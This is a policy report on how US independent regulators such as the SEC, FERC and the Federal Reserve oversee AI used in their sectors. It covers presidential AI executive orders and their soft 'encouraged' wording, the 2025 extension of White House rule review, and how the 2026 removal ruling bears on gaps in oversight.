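# Independent Regulators and Presidential AI Orders in the United States: Coverage Gaps and the Power to Remove Commissioners

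## What independent regulators are and which AI uses they oversee

Independent regulatory agencies are federal bodies that write and enforce the rules for one field, such as banking, securities trading, electricity or telephone service, and that Congress partly insulated from the president's control. Most are led by a commission of several members rather than a single head like a Cabinet secretary. Congress has created no general AI regulator, so these agencies handle AI as it arises in the businesses they already supervise. For example, a bank may use a model to score loan applicants, a broker may use software to pick trades, and a data center may request a connection to the power grid. The bank, the broker and the data center are all deployment sites, meaning institutions or facilities where people use AI or supply its power.

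For most of a century, presidents chose who led these agencies but mostly asked for their help on policy, whereas they gave departments orders. That arrangement is breaking down. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will (for any reason, including disagreement over policy) and overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Whether the power to fire commissioners would lead regulators to address more AI risks depends on why they do not address those risks now, and the reasons differ by regulator.

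### How Congress builds a commission, and why

The model for independent regulators is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) describes its design. The president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. They served staggered six-year terms, so a new president took over a body that predecessors had mostly filled. They could not work for a railroad or own a stake in one. The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in ...", a phrase that Congress has since copied into many other statutes. Limiting dismissal to stated reasons in this way is called for-cause removal protection. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)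 has a very similar design, with five members, five-year terms, the same cap of three per party and the same three grounds for removal.

Congress does not give every board all of these features. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (March 2026) counted 33 boards with at least one full-time member whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and found a for-cause clause in the statutes of 16. Party-balance rules are more common, covering 23 of the 33 according to the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*, which predates the June ruling. The Congressional Research Service notes that a fixed term by itself may discourage a president from removing a member early but does not prevent it.

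Congress's reasons for creating independent commissions have changed over time. Datla and Revesz report that nobody used the word "independence" in the 1887 debates over the ICC's structure, and the commission spent its first two years inside the Department of the Interior. Congress wanted impartial experts who would spend years on one subject, away from departments that it thought sluggish or too close to the industries concerned. Influential members of Congress came to see the commissions as a counterweight to a strong White House only in the 1930s. The Supreme Court gave that view legal force in 1935, after Franklin Roosevelt had tried to dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy.

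By the 1960s, critics were arguing that the commissions had fallen under the influence of the industries they regulated, made no better decisions than executive departments did, and needed more presidential control to serve the public interest again. This criticism also applies to AI. A commission may ignore a risk because the firms it supervises want it to, and independence from the president does not prevent this.

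A commission's chair has more power than its other members. Staff report to the chair, who also decides what comes to a vote. The president names FERC's chair from among its members, and does the same at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under a 1950 reorganization plan, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commission* still cites. The president also picks the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), but the U.S. Code requires Senate confirmation and sets a five-year term as chair. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Phillips describes a dispute at the FDIC when Democrats on the board outnumbered its Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, three to one. The Democrats wanted to publish a request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the agency's general counsel refused. They could vote down the chair's proposals but had no way to advance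 their own. So a president who picks the chair controls much of the agenda without firing anybody, although a new rule still needs a majority.

### The president's levers

Besides the choice of chair, a president has five levers over these bodies: appointment, removal, the budget, review of draft rules and executive orders.

A party cap keeps the president's party from taking more than a bare majority of seats, but the president can leave the other seats empty. The Partnership for Public Service found that the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats to party-balanced bodies since President Trump returned to office in 2025. Nine boards, including the FDIC and the SEC, had no member from the opposition party.

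Removal gets the most attention. Datla and Revesz argue that dismissing any agency head does a president some political damage, and that a for-cause clause adds to the damage by making the firing more conspicuous and inviting a lawsuit. It was never clear how much such a clause forbade. When they wrote in 2013, the Supreme Court had not defined the three usual grounds for removal, and no recent president had tested them in court. That restraint ended in 2025. By the Partnership's count, before the June 2026 ruling President Trump had fired or tried to fire 20 members protected by a for-cause clause, as well as 16 Democrats on 11 party-balanced bodies that had no such clause.

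The power to fire officials may give a president less control than it appears to. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose work Datla and Revesz discuss, argued that this power helps less where Congress has insulated an agency in other ways, and that it can sometimes weaken a president's control.

Independent funding is one way to insulate an agency from presidential control. Most agencies send their budget requests through the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The FTC once claimed an exemption, arguing that whoever controls an agency's budget controls its policy. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, are better insulated because they rely on their own earnings, insurance premiums or fees instead of yearly appropriations.

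OMB also houses the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews draft rules before agencies issue them. Presidents long exempted independent agencies from this review, although Datla and Revesz thought the law did not require the exemption. A 2025 executive order ended it. Executive orders on AI that told departments what they "shall" do usually had only an encouragement clause for independent agencies, under which those agencies "are encouraged" to act.

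### Eight regulators and where they meet AI

Eight agencies oversee most of the financial, energy and communications settings where AI is used. Their jurisdictions come from much older laws that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

| Regulator | Leadership | AI deployment sites in its field | Does its statute expressly limit removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | Seven governors, 14-year terms | Bank holding companies, and state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System | Yes: "for cause" |
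| FDIC | Five directors, including the Comptroller of the Currency and the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; party cap | Insured state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System | No |
| OCC | One Comptroller, five-year term | National banks and federal savings associations | No, but the president must give the Senate reasons |
| SEC | Five commissioners, five-year terms, party cap | Stock exchanges, brokers and investment advisers that trade or advise with AI | No |
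| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Five commissioners, five-year terms, party cap | Futures and other derivatives markets, including automated trading | No |
| FERC | Five commissioners, five-year terms, party cap | Interstate transmission lines and wholesale power sales on which data centers draw | Yes: three grounds |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Five commissioners, five-year terms | Nuclear plants, including those that supply data centers | Yes: three grounds |
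| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Five commissioners, party cap | Telephone and broadcast networks that carry AI-generated voices | No |

Only three of the eight agencies, the Federal Reserve, FERC and the NRC, have an express removal limit. Two surveys made 13 years apart, by Datla and Revesz and by the Congressional Research Service (March 2026), list removal clauses for these three and none for the FDIC, the SEC, the CFTC or the FCC. A law firm guide, K&L Gates' *Independent Agencies Quick Guide* (2025), also lists no explicit limit for the FDIC or the FCC. For the OCC, the section of the U.S. Code headed *Comptroller of the Currency; appointment; term* (2023) lets the president remove the Comptroller "upon reasons to be communicated by him to the Senate". The president must explain the dismissal, but the section does not restrict the reasons.

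In practice, commissioners were often treated as protected from removal even though these statutes don't say so. A federal appeals court accepted in 1988 that SEC commissioners had for-cause protection, and both sides in a 2010 Supreme Court case assumed it. No court had settled the question for the FDIC, according to the National Law Review. Presidents were also cautious about firing these commissioners, partly because of legal doubt and partly because a firing would have hurt them politically. The 2026 ruling therefore had no clause to strike down for these four agencies, but it made the old assumption of implied protection much harder to defend.

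### A list that does not match the protected agencies

Executive orders that set independent regulatory agencies apart generally rely on a definition in the Paperwork Reduction Act, at 44 U.S.C. 3502(5). Congress wrote that definition for a narrow purpose. The Act lets OMB veto agencies' requests for information from the public, and it lets an independent regulatory agency with two or more members override the veto. The definition in the U.S. Code (2020) lists 19 bodies, plus any similar agency that Congress designates by statute. All eight regulators in the table are on the list.

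The list only partly matches the 16 boards that the Congressional Research Service found to have a for-cause removal clause. It names ten of them and omits five, including the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The remaining one, the Surface Transportation Board, can be covered indirectly. The list still includes the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress abolished as of 1996, and under the abolishing law a reference to the commission can count as a reference to the board, which took over its work.

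Other agencies on the list have no clause protecting their leaders from removal, including the SEC, the CFTC, the FCC and the FDIC. The same is true of the OCC, a Treasury Department bureau with a single head, which was added to the list in 2010. An order that only encouraged the listed agencies to comply therefore left out of its requirements some officials whom the president could arguably have fired all along. The term "independent regulatory agency", as executive orders use it, identifies the agencies on the list but not which officials are protected from removal.

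Datla and Revesz checked 81 agencies for seven features associated with independence: removal protection, a fixed term, a multi-member head, party balance, authority to litigate without the Justice Department, authority to send budgets and comments directly to Congress, and power to decide cases. Twenty-three of the agencies had statutory removal protection. No single feature was common to every agency considered independent, and several also appeared in agencies not generally considered independent. The director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, for instance, serves a fixed term.

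They concluded that agencies range from more to less independent of the president. From this they inferred a legal rule that a president may treat an independent agency like a department unless a statute forbids it.

Marshall Breger and Gary Edles, who had surveyed 32 independent agencies, called removal protection the critical element of independence, although only 17 had an explicit clause. They held that the law reasonably implied protection for the rest. Datla and Revesz objected that Breger and Edles never said what triggers the implication. The history favors the view that independence is a continuum, since presidents treated the SEC, which has no clause, much as they treated commissions that have one. The firings since 2025 also support that view, because they reached protected and unprotected members alike. When a president was willing to break with custom, the clause alone did not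 keep members in office while the courts considered the matter.

### Coordination without command

Even a president who fully controlled every commission would face the problem that Congress divides authority over the same subject among several agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that such overlaps are pervasive and stubborn, and that merging agencies would not solve the problems they cause, which leaves managing the overlaps as the remaining option. According to a review of their article on the legal site Jotwell, fifteen federal agencies have a part in food safety and at least seven in finance.

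Agencies can coordinate through interaction requirements, which may, for example, oblige one agency to consult another before it acts. They can also sign formal agreements, usually memoranda of understanding, that set out who will handle what and which information they will share. In joint policymaking, several agencies develop a common rule, and each adopts it under its own statute.

Standing councils serve the same purpose. The heads of all five financial regulators in the table sit on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs. The council can recommend that one of them adopt a rule, but it cannot write the rule. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a Cambridge University Press article, cites research by Saito (2020) that found agencies began most joint policymaking themselves, without a requirement from Congress or the president.

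Coordination of this kind is limited by the agencies' willingness and legal powers. An agency can let a memorandum lapse, and two agencies without power over an AI developer do not gain any by signing one. A memorandum can, however, be a good way for one agency to share facts that another needs.

### Four kinds of gap

A coverage gap is an AI use or risk that no federal body is both able and assigned to address, or that the responsible body does not address. These gaps have different causes, so they need different remedies. The four labels below were coined for this report and have no legal standing.

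A mandate gap exists because a presidential order does not bind the regulator concerned. If an order requires departments to assess AI risks in their sectors but only encourages the SEC to do so, AI risks at brokers and exchanges may go unassessed.

An authority gap exists because no statute gives the regulator power over the activity. Only Congress can grant that power, so neither a presidential order nor a more obedient commissioner can close the gap.

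An information gap exists when one body knows about an AI risk but the body that supervises the site where the AI is used does not. For example, a federal testing office might learn that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is vulnerable to a particular attack. If bank examiners never hear of it, they will keep reviewing banks that depend on the model without taking the weakness into account.

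An action gap exists because a regulator with the power and the facts chooses not to act or lacks the staff.

Removal at will can narrow a mandate gap, because a commissioner who can be fired over policy has reason to treat a president's encouragement as an order. It could also close an action gap caused by a commission's reluctance, or just as easily open one if the president wanted the commission to leave AI alone. It would not close a gap caused by a shortage of examiners.

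### One telephone call, link by link

A bank might lease an AI model from a vendor, run it in a data center connected to a nuclear plant, and use it to call customers about late loan payments. Federal oversight of this arrangement divides as follows.

- The bank's charter decides who supervises it. A national bank answers to the OCC, a state-chartered bank in the Federal Reserve System to the Federal Reserve, and any other insured state bank to the FDIC. If the bank has a holding company, the Federal Reserve supervises that as well.
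- None of the eight regulators licenses the model. Bank regulators can ask how the bank tests it and can examine the services that the vendor performs for the bank, but they have no general say over how a developer trains a model or sells it to others. The FTC can pursue a vendor that deceives its customers.
- No federal agency licenses data centers as such. A bank regulator cares about this one because an outage would stop the bank's systems.
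- FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. State commissions handle retail sales, so a good deal may turn on who sells the data center its electricity.
- The NRC licenses the reactor and inspects it for safety. If the plant burned gas, the NRC would have no part in the matter.
- The FCC regulates the call itself, including calls that use an artificial voice.

The SEC would have oversight if the model also recommended a fund to the customer, and the CFTC would if the model traded futures for the bank.

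Suppose an update makes the model misstate what customers owe. The FCC can ask whether customers agreed to such calls, but it does not oversee whether the amounts are correct. The bank's regulator can make the bank correct its accounts. If the vendor also sells the model to hospitals for billing, no bank regulator has authority over those sales, which creates an authority gap. If the vendor reported the fault to a federal testing office but the bank's examiners never heard about it, there is an information gap. If the examiners did hear but had nobody to send, there is an action gap.

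The president's power to make a bank's regulator move faster depends on the bank's charter. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, has no express protection from dismissal. The governors of the Federal Reserve, which supervises state-chartered member banks, do have that protection, and the Supreme Court left it in place. If the same AI model made the same mistake at one bank of each kind, the president could fire the Comptroller but would need cause to remove the governors.

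## The 2023 order that encouraged regulators to act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. It assigned work to most of the federal government, on subjects from biological weapons to hiring software. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, says that department heads "shall" finish most of their tasks by fixed dates, while independent regulatory agencies "are encouraged, as they deem appropriate," to help. A regulator could ignore this encouragement without violating the order, so there was a mandate gap wherever an independent agency was the main supervisor. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so there are just under fifteen months of evidence on what the mandatory and voluntary wording achieved.

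### What departments had to do and regulators could choose to do

Section 3(a) of the order defines "agency" as federal agencies in general "except for the independent regulatory agencies described in 44 U.S.C. 3502(5)". Tasks assigned to "agencies" therefore did not apply to any of the eight financial, energy and communications regulators. The general principles in section 2, such as testing AI systems before use and protecting privacy, did not formally bind them either. To address independent regulators, the White House wrote separate sentences, including a few for named bodies.

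| Section and subject | What department heads had to do | What independent regulators could choose to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3(a)(i): AI risks to critical infrastructure | Assess the risks within 90 days, and at least yearly after that, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Contribute to the assessments |
| 4.3(a)(iv): safety guidelines | Work with the White House on steps to make the guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory | Consider whether to make guidance mandatory in their own fields |
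| 7.3(b): bias in lending and appraisals | No matching task | The heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) could consider requiring firms to check their models |
| 7.3(c): tenant screening and housing advertisements | The housing secretary had to issue guidance within 180 days | The CFPB's director could issue guidance as well |
| 8(a): consumers and financial stability | Separate tasks in health care, transportation and education, most with deadlines | Consider using their full range of powers, and consider new rules |
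| 8(e): communications | No matching task | The FCC could consider a list of actions on networks and robocalls |

The word "shall" did not impose an absolute duty, since departments had to follow the principles in section 2 only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". But a department usually had a deadline and a named official to receive the result, while an independent regulator usually had neither.

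Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The government divides it into 16 sectors and gives each at least one lead body, called a sector risk management agency. The Treasury leads for financial services, the Energy Department for energy, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for communications and nuclear plants. Section 4.3(a)(i) required these departments to write the AI risk assessments, but participation was optional for the regulators that examine banks, license reactors and oversee interstate transmission lines.

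Section 4.3(a)(iv) was the part of the order most likely to lead to binding rules for companies that run critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security first had to write safety guidelines based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The president's national security adviser and budget director then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making the guidelines mandatory. The order only encouraged independent regulators to "consider whether to mandate guidance", which a commission could do without adopting any rule.

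Section 8(a) was the broadest of the order's nonbinding clauses on independent regulators. Biden encouraged them to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, and to address risks to financial stability. He also suggested that they clarify how existing rules apply to AI, including regulated firms' duties to investigate and monitor AI services bought from others and to be able to explain their use of AI models. This was useful advice for a bank that leases a model from a vendor, but it could not give the bank's regulator any new power over the vendor.

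The FCC clause was more specific. It listed spectrum sharing, network security and AI-assisted robocalls, and mentioned rulemaking as one way to deal with the calls. The FCC later acted against calls with AI-generated voices, using powers Congress had given it long before.

### The same wording in 2013

The encouragement clauses followed a ten-year-old model, Executive Order 13636 on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which President Obama signed in February 2013. He told NIST to write a security framework, and told the agencies that regulate infrastructure security to review a draft and report whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on it. The law firm Mintz's *Summary of Final Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2013) noted that the FCC did not have to take part because it was an independent regulatory agency. The White House used the phrase "are encouraged to"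 for independent regulators. The order's consultation section listed them among the parties whose advice DHS should consider, along with infrastructure owners and state and local governments.

After NIST published the framework, White House staff explained this treatment in a blog post, stating that an executive order "can only direct Executive Branch agencies, not independent regulators". They also acknowledged that independent regulators oversee much of critical infrastructure. The White House therefore knew, nine years before it took the same approach to AI, that a review confined to departments would leave out large parts of that infrastructure.

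The review in Obama's 2013 order required agencies to determine whether they had the legal authority to act. Biden's 2023 clause went straight to steps for making guidelines mandatory, without requiring agencies to identify where they might lack authority.

### Seventeen assessments that did not measure risk

The lead agencies met their first deadline, sending DHS an assessment for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure by late January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 in December 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares each assessment with six activities that auditors drew from federal guidance on risk, and none covered all six.

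| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Sixteen were partial and one did not cover this; only one gave the likelihood of a risk |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both the likelihood and the size of the harm |
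| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 of 17 | One had none |
| Match the remedies to the risks | 0 of 17 | Seven were partial and ten did not attempt it |

The agencies could list the uses of AI in their sectors and sensible precautions, such as testing, backup systems and kill switches. They could not rank the dangers because they had not estimated how likely each one was. One assessment, which covered the use of AI to configure and run networks, mentioned multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable but did not specify them.

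Agency officials told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on a fast-changing technology. DHS also contributed to the problem because most agencies followed its template, which left out likelihood, level of risk and how remedies matched risks. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood.

GAO did not say which sector had which weakness, because the assessments might contain sensitive information. The public therefore cannot tell from the review whether the Treasury's work on banks was better or worse than the Energy Department's work on the grid.

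It is also unclear how much the independent regulators contributed. The nine agencies in GAO's count were seven departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. None is an independent regulatory agency. But the trade publication Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports, without naming them, that "relevant independent regulatory agencies" also completed assessments in January 2024 and helped DHS with the guidelines that followed. Both accounts can be true because GAO examined only what the lead agencies submitted. Some regulators probably did respond to the encouragement, but the public record does not show which ones or what they added. Industry's role is better documented. Of the 18 private-sector councils GAO surveyed, 17 confirmed that their lead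 agency had asked for their views.

The second round of assessments was due by the end of January 2025, days after Trump revoked the order. DHS had agreed to fix its guidance by 31 March 2025. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new target of 31 March 2027. DHS told GAO that it could not develop any sector risk assessments until the government finished a wider review of infrastructure policy, which Trump had ordered in March 2025.

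### The guidelines stayed voluntary

DHS published the safety guidelines on 26 April 2024, just before Biden's 180-day deadline. They divide the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or installation of AI. According to Industrial Cyber, the lead agencies had found that their sectors mostly used AI for work that was already partly automated, and that predictive systems were the most common type. The guidelines adapt NIST's four steps for infrastructure companies: assigning responsibility for AI within the company, understanding where it is in use, measuring the risks and managing them.

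The White House had 240 days from that date, until 22 December 2024, to coordinate steps toward mandatory rules. Trump revoked the order 29 days after that deadline. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes another voluntary DHS document, a November 2024 framework that proposes responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. In a note on that framework, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called the federal approach to AI "lighter-touch". Four days before the deadline, GAO still described the April guidelines as something companies "can follow". No department or independent regulator had made the guidelines binding by the time the order ended.

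Biden commanded the departments to act but only encouraged the independent regulators to do so. The command produced 17 assessments on time, which a purely voluntary request might not have done, but it produced no measurement of risk and no binding rule. If the White House had written "shall" for the SEC or FERC, it would probably have gained only a few more assessments by January 2025, based on the same flawed template. Bank examiners or reactor inspectors might have had better data than the departments, but they would have faced the same 90-day limit.

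The comparison is limited because the order lasted only fifteen months, a short time for federal rulemaking, and its step toward mandatory guidelines came last in the schedule. A second term for the same administration might have shown a difference between the departments, which were ordered to act, and the independent regulators, which were only encouraged to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump ended both the departments' duties and the encouragement to regulators through Executive Order 14148, though some tasks in his AI security order of June 2026 resemble Biden's.

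### Did the Constitution require the soft wording?

The White House explained the 2013 order on legal grounds, saying that presidents cannot direct independent regulators. That explanation still had some basis in 2023, because the Supreme Court's 1935 decision protecting FTC commissioners from removal was in force, and a president who cannot dismiss an official for disobedience has little means of enforcing an order. But if removal protection were the reason for the soft wording, that wording should appear only for officials who had the protection.

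Section 7.3 does not fit this explanation. The CFPB and the FHFA each have a single director, and the Supreme Court had struck down the for-cause protection of both, in *Seila Law* (2020) and *Collins* (2021). By October 2023 Biden could have fired either director for any reason, just as he could the housing secretary. Yet in the same sentence of Section 7.3(c), the housing secretary "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening and online housing advertisements, while the CFPB's director "is encouraged to" do so.

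Two other bodies show that the order did not carefully match its commands to the president's power to fire. The Comptroller of the Currency fell outside the commands despite having no express protection from dismissal. In section 7.3(d), Biden only encouraged the Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board, which sets accessibility standards and is not on the list.

Custom explains more of the order's wording. The definition of "agency" in Biden's 2023 order reappears word for word in his January 2025 order on data centers, and the 2013 order had separated independent regulators in much the same way. The CFPB and the FHFA were both still on the statutory list because Congress had not removed them after the Court's rulings, so anyone who copied the standard definition would exclude them without thinking about it. But custom is not a complete explanation. Section 7.3 names the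 two directors individually, so the drafters had them in mind when they chose to encourage rather than direct them.

They may have been thinking of the agencies' remaining statutory independence. The Court removed the limits on dismissing the directors and left the rest of both laws in place. The U.S. Code still describes the CFPB as an "independent bureau" within the Federal Reserve System, funded by the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations, and the FHFA as an "independent agency". A lawyer could argue that Congress wanted the director, not the president, to decide whether to write a rule. But Congress also gives many powers directly to department heads, including the housing secretary, whom Biden did command. The argument works only if the word "independent" has legal force of its own once removal protection is gone, a question the Supreme Court had not decided.

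Caution about lawsuits is another plausible reason for the wording, though the order does not explain it. A lender challenging a new CFPB rule on underwriting models could have argued that the director had obeyed the president instead of weighing the evidence. The agency's lawyers could have responded by pointing to the phrase "as they deem appropriate." The CFPB was under particular legal pressure at the time. On 3 October 2023, less than four weeks before Biden signed the order, the Supreme Court had heard arguments about whether the agency's funding was constitutional.

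Biden may not have needed to give orders, because a request to officials whom the president has picked and can fire may work about as well. On the day of the *Collins* ruling in June 2021, two years before section 7.3 was drafted, he dismissed the FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, whom Trump had appointed. He later appointed Sandra Thompson to the post. The CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, was also his appointee.

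The evidence suggests that the Constitution did not require the soft wording for these two agencies. The drafters probably followed custom, and doubts about statutes and litigation gave them little reason to depart from it. The constitutional explanation was stronger for the Federal Reserve, FERC and the NRC, whose members had express protection from removal, but even there it conflicted with Datla and Revesz's reading of the law.

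### The data center order of January 2025

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), which aimed to get large AI data centers built on federal land. It set a target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The sites need grid connections, and FERC regulates interstate transmission, but section 3(a) again excludes independent regulatory agencies such as FERC from the definition of "agency".

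The White House gave the grid work to the Secretary of Energy instead. The secretary had 60 days to require transmission companies and regional grid operators to report spare capacity and unused connection rights, and 120 days to list the most promising underused connection points. Other tasks covered new transmission lines, transformer shortages and a request for information about how large electricity users connect to the grid. FERC's chair appears only as someone the Interior Department was to consult when it looked for land suitable for clean power plants. The FTC's chair was "encouraged" to join talks about how the choice of developers would affect competition.

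The Energy Department could collect facts under this arrangement, but it could not rewrite FERC's rules on connections. Similarly, Biden told the defense and energy secretaries to list ten sites where new reactors could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035, and to plan for licensing, but he gave no task to the NRC, which licenses commercial reactors.

It is unclear whether even the instruction to speed up permits covered independent regulators. It applied to the "agency members" of a federal permitting council and to any other agency that issues a relevant permit. FERC and the NRC sit on that council, but the order's definition of "agency" excludes them.

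This omission had less time to have an effect than the encouragement clauses in the 2023 order. Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 in July 2025, months before its first construction target, through Executive Order 14318, his own order on data center permits.

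## The 2025 order that put independent agencies under White House review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on 18 February 2025, four weeks after he revoked Biden's AI order. It does not mention AI, but it matters to AI oversight because it says independent regulatory agencies "shall" send their significant draft rules to OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, before publishing them. Earlier presidents had relied on encouragement with these agencies. The order closed the mandate gap for regulatory review at all eight financial, energy and communications regulators, apart from some of the Federal Reserve's work. But OIRA can only review rules that agencies decide to write, and few of the drafts it has received since the order appear to concern AI.

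### Forty-four years of review without the independent agencies

President Reagan began the systematic review of draft rules in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291. Departments had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules and send the drafts to OIRA, which could hold them back. Reagan exempted independent agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had told the White House that parts of the order could probably apply to them but warned of a confrontation with Congress.

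President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs the process. He kept the exemption from review but required independent agencies to list their planned rules in a government-wide agenda and to describe the most important ones in a yearly plan. The White House could therefore see what the SEC or the FCC intended to do, but had no formal way to stop it. President Obama's 2011 order on independent agencies said only that they "should" follow the general principles of good regulation.

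The Office of Legal Counsel returned to the question in October 2019 and concluded that a president could extend OIRA review to independent agencies. One obstacle was the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which requires commissions to hold their meetings in public. The lawyers reasoned that a "meeting" under the Act needs enough commissioners to act for the agency, so private talks between OIRA and the chair or the staff would not count. Trump did not act on this opinion in his first term.

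Graham and Noe (2026) describe the extension as a reform with long-standing bipartisan support, in an article that otherwise criticizes Richard Revesz's account of White House review. In 2013, Revesz had questioned whether the exemption for independent agencies was legally necessary. He later ran OIRA under President Biden, who kept the exemption.

### What the order requires

Trump extended the review to independent regulatory agencies by changing the definition of "agency" in Executive Order 12866, which had excluded them, much as Biden's AI orders did. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), includes them in the definition and adds the Federal Election Commission. Agencies must now send OIRA every stage of a significant rule, including early notices in which they only ask the public questions.

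The order also gives the White House four other kinds of control:

- **Consultation.** The chairs of independent agencies must regularly coordinate their policies and priorities with OMB and two White House policy councils. They must submit their strategic plans to OMB for clearance, and each agency must create a post for a White House liaison.
- **Performance standards.** OMB sets standards and objectives for agency heads, a term that covers ordinary commissioners as well as chairs, and reports to the president on how well they meet them.
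- **Apportionments.** OMB releases the money that Congress appropriates in portions, called apportionments. The order lets it adjust these to suit the president's priorities and forbid spending on particular activities, so long as the law allows it.
- **Legal interpretation.** The president's and attorney general's opinions on questions of law bind all executive branch employees. No employee may take a contrary position in a rule, in guidance or in court without permission.

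Some of these powers could affect AI oversight more directly than the review of rules. For instance, OMB could stop a commission from spending appropriated money on a team that studies AI trading software. It has less control over the bank regulators, which raise their own money. OMB can move money toward AI work within the limits Congress sets, but it cannot provide more examiners than Congress has funded.

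An attorney general could use the power over legal interpretation to address authority gaps, by adopting a broad reading of an old statute and requiring a regulator's staff to apply it to AI developers. Courts would still decide whether that reading was correct. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) reports that the government has since won about half of its disputes over statutory meaning, compared with about 70% before.

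Trump partly exempted the Federal Reserve from the order. The order does not apply to the Board of Governors or to the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, "in its conduct of monetary policy". It covers the Board only in matters "directly related to its supervision and regulation of financial institutions". A Federal Reserve rule on how banks test their AI models would therefore fall under the order, while a decision to use AI forecasts in setting interest rates would not.

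### One draft rule, step by step

Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, issued instructions for carrying out the order in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025). He gave agencies four days, from 17 to 21 April 2025, to begin full compliance. To see how the process works, suppose that the SEC wants to require brokers to test any AI system that recommends investments.

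1. **Notice.** The SEC puts the planned rule on a list that it sends to OIRA and states whether it considers the rule significant. OIRA decides, normally within ten business days. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflict with another agency's work, or materially change federal spending programs. It also qualifies if it raises "novel legal or policy issues", so even a cheap AI rule would probably be significant.
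2. **Submission.** The SEC sends a complete draft with an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. The draft must represent the views of the agency as a whole, which for a commission normally means a vote.
3. **Circulation.** OIRA distributes the draft to White House offices and to other agencies with an interest in the subject, which may include independent ones such as the CFTC. All comments between agencies pass through OIRA. Companies and advocacy groups can request meetings, and OIRA publishes who attended and what documents they brought.
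4. **Decision.** Reviewers check the draft against the statute, the economic analysis and the president's priorities. This can take up to 90 days. OIRA may clear the draft with or without changes or return it for reconsideration, and the SEC may withdraw it.
5. **Adoption.** The commissioners vote on the cleared version. If they make a substantive change, the draft has to go back to OIRA.

The SEC then publishes the proposal, collects public comments and goes through review again before it issues the final rule. If each stage took the full 90 days, the two reviews would add six months, and reviewing an early notice asking for public views would add another three. Clark noted that many reviews finish well before the limit.

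Since 2017, FCC chairs have published most draft rules three weeks before the vote, but Clark forbade agencies to release drafts before review ends unless a statute requires it. He also told commissioners not to reveal the substance of a draft in their statements after voting to send it to OIRA. *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (Communications Daily, May 2025) reported on the resulting confusion. The process probably gives a commission's chair more influence, because OIRA deals with the chair and staff, and the other commissioners may not see the negotiated text until they vote on it.

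Circulating draft rules among agencies could narrow some information gaps. A department that knows of a weakness in a widely used AI model might see the SEC's draft and alert the SEC. But this can happen only when the SEC has drafted a rule, and agencies comment on the rule rather than on what examiners find at particular brokers.

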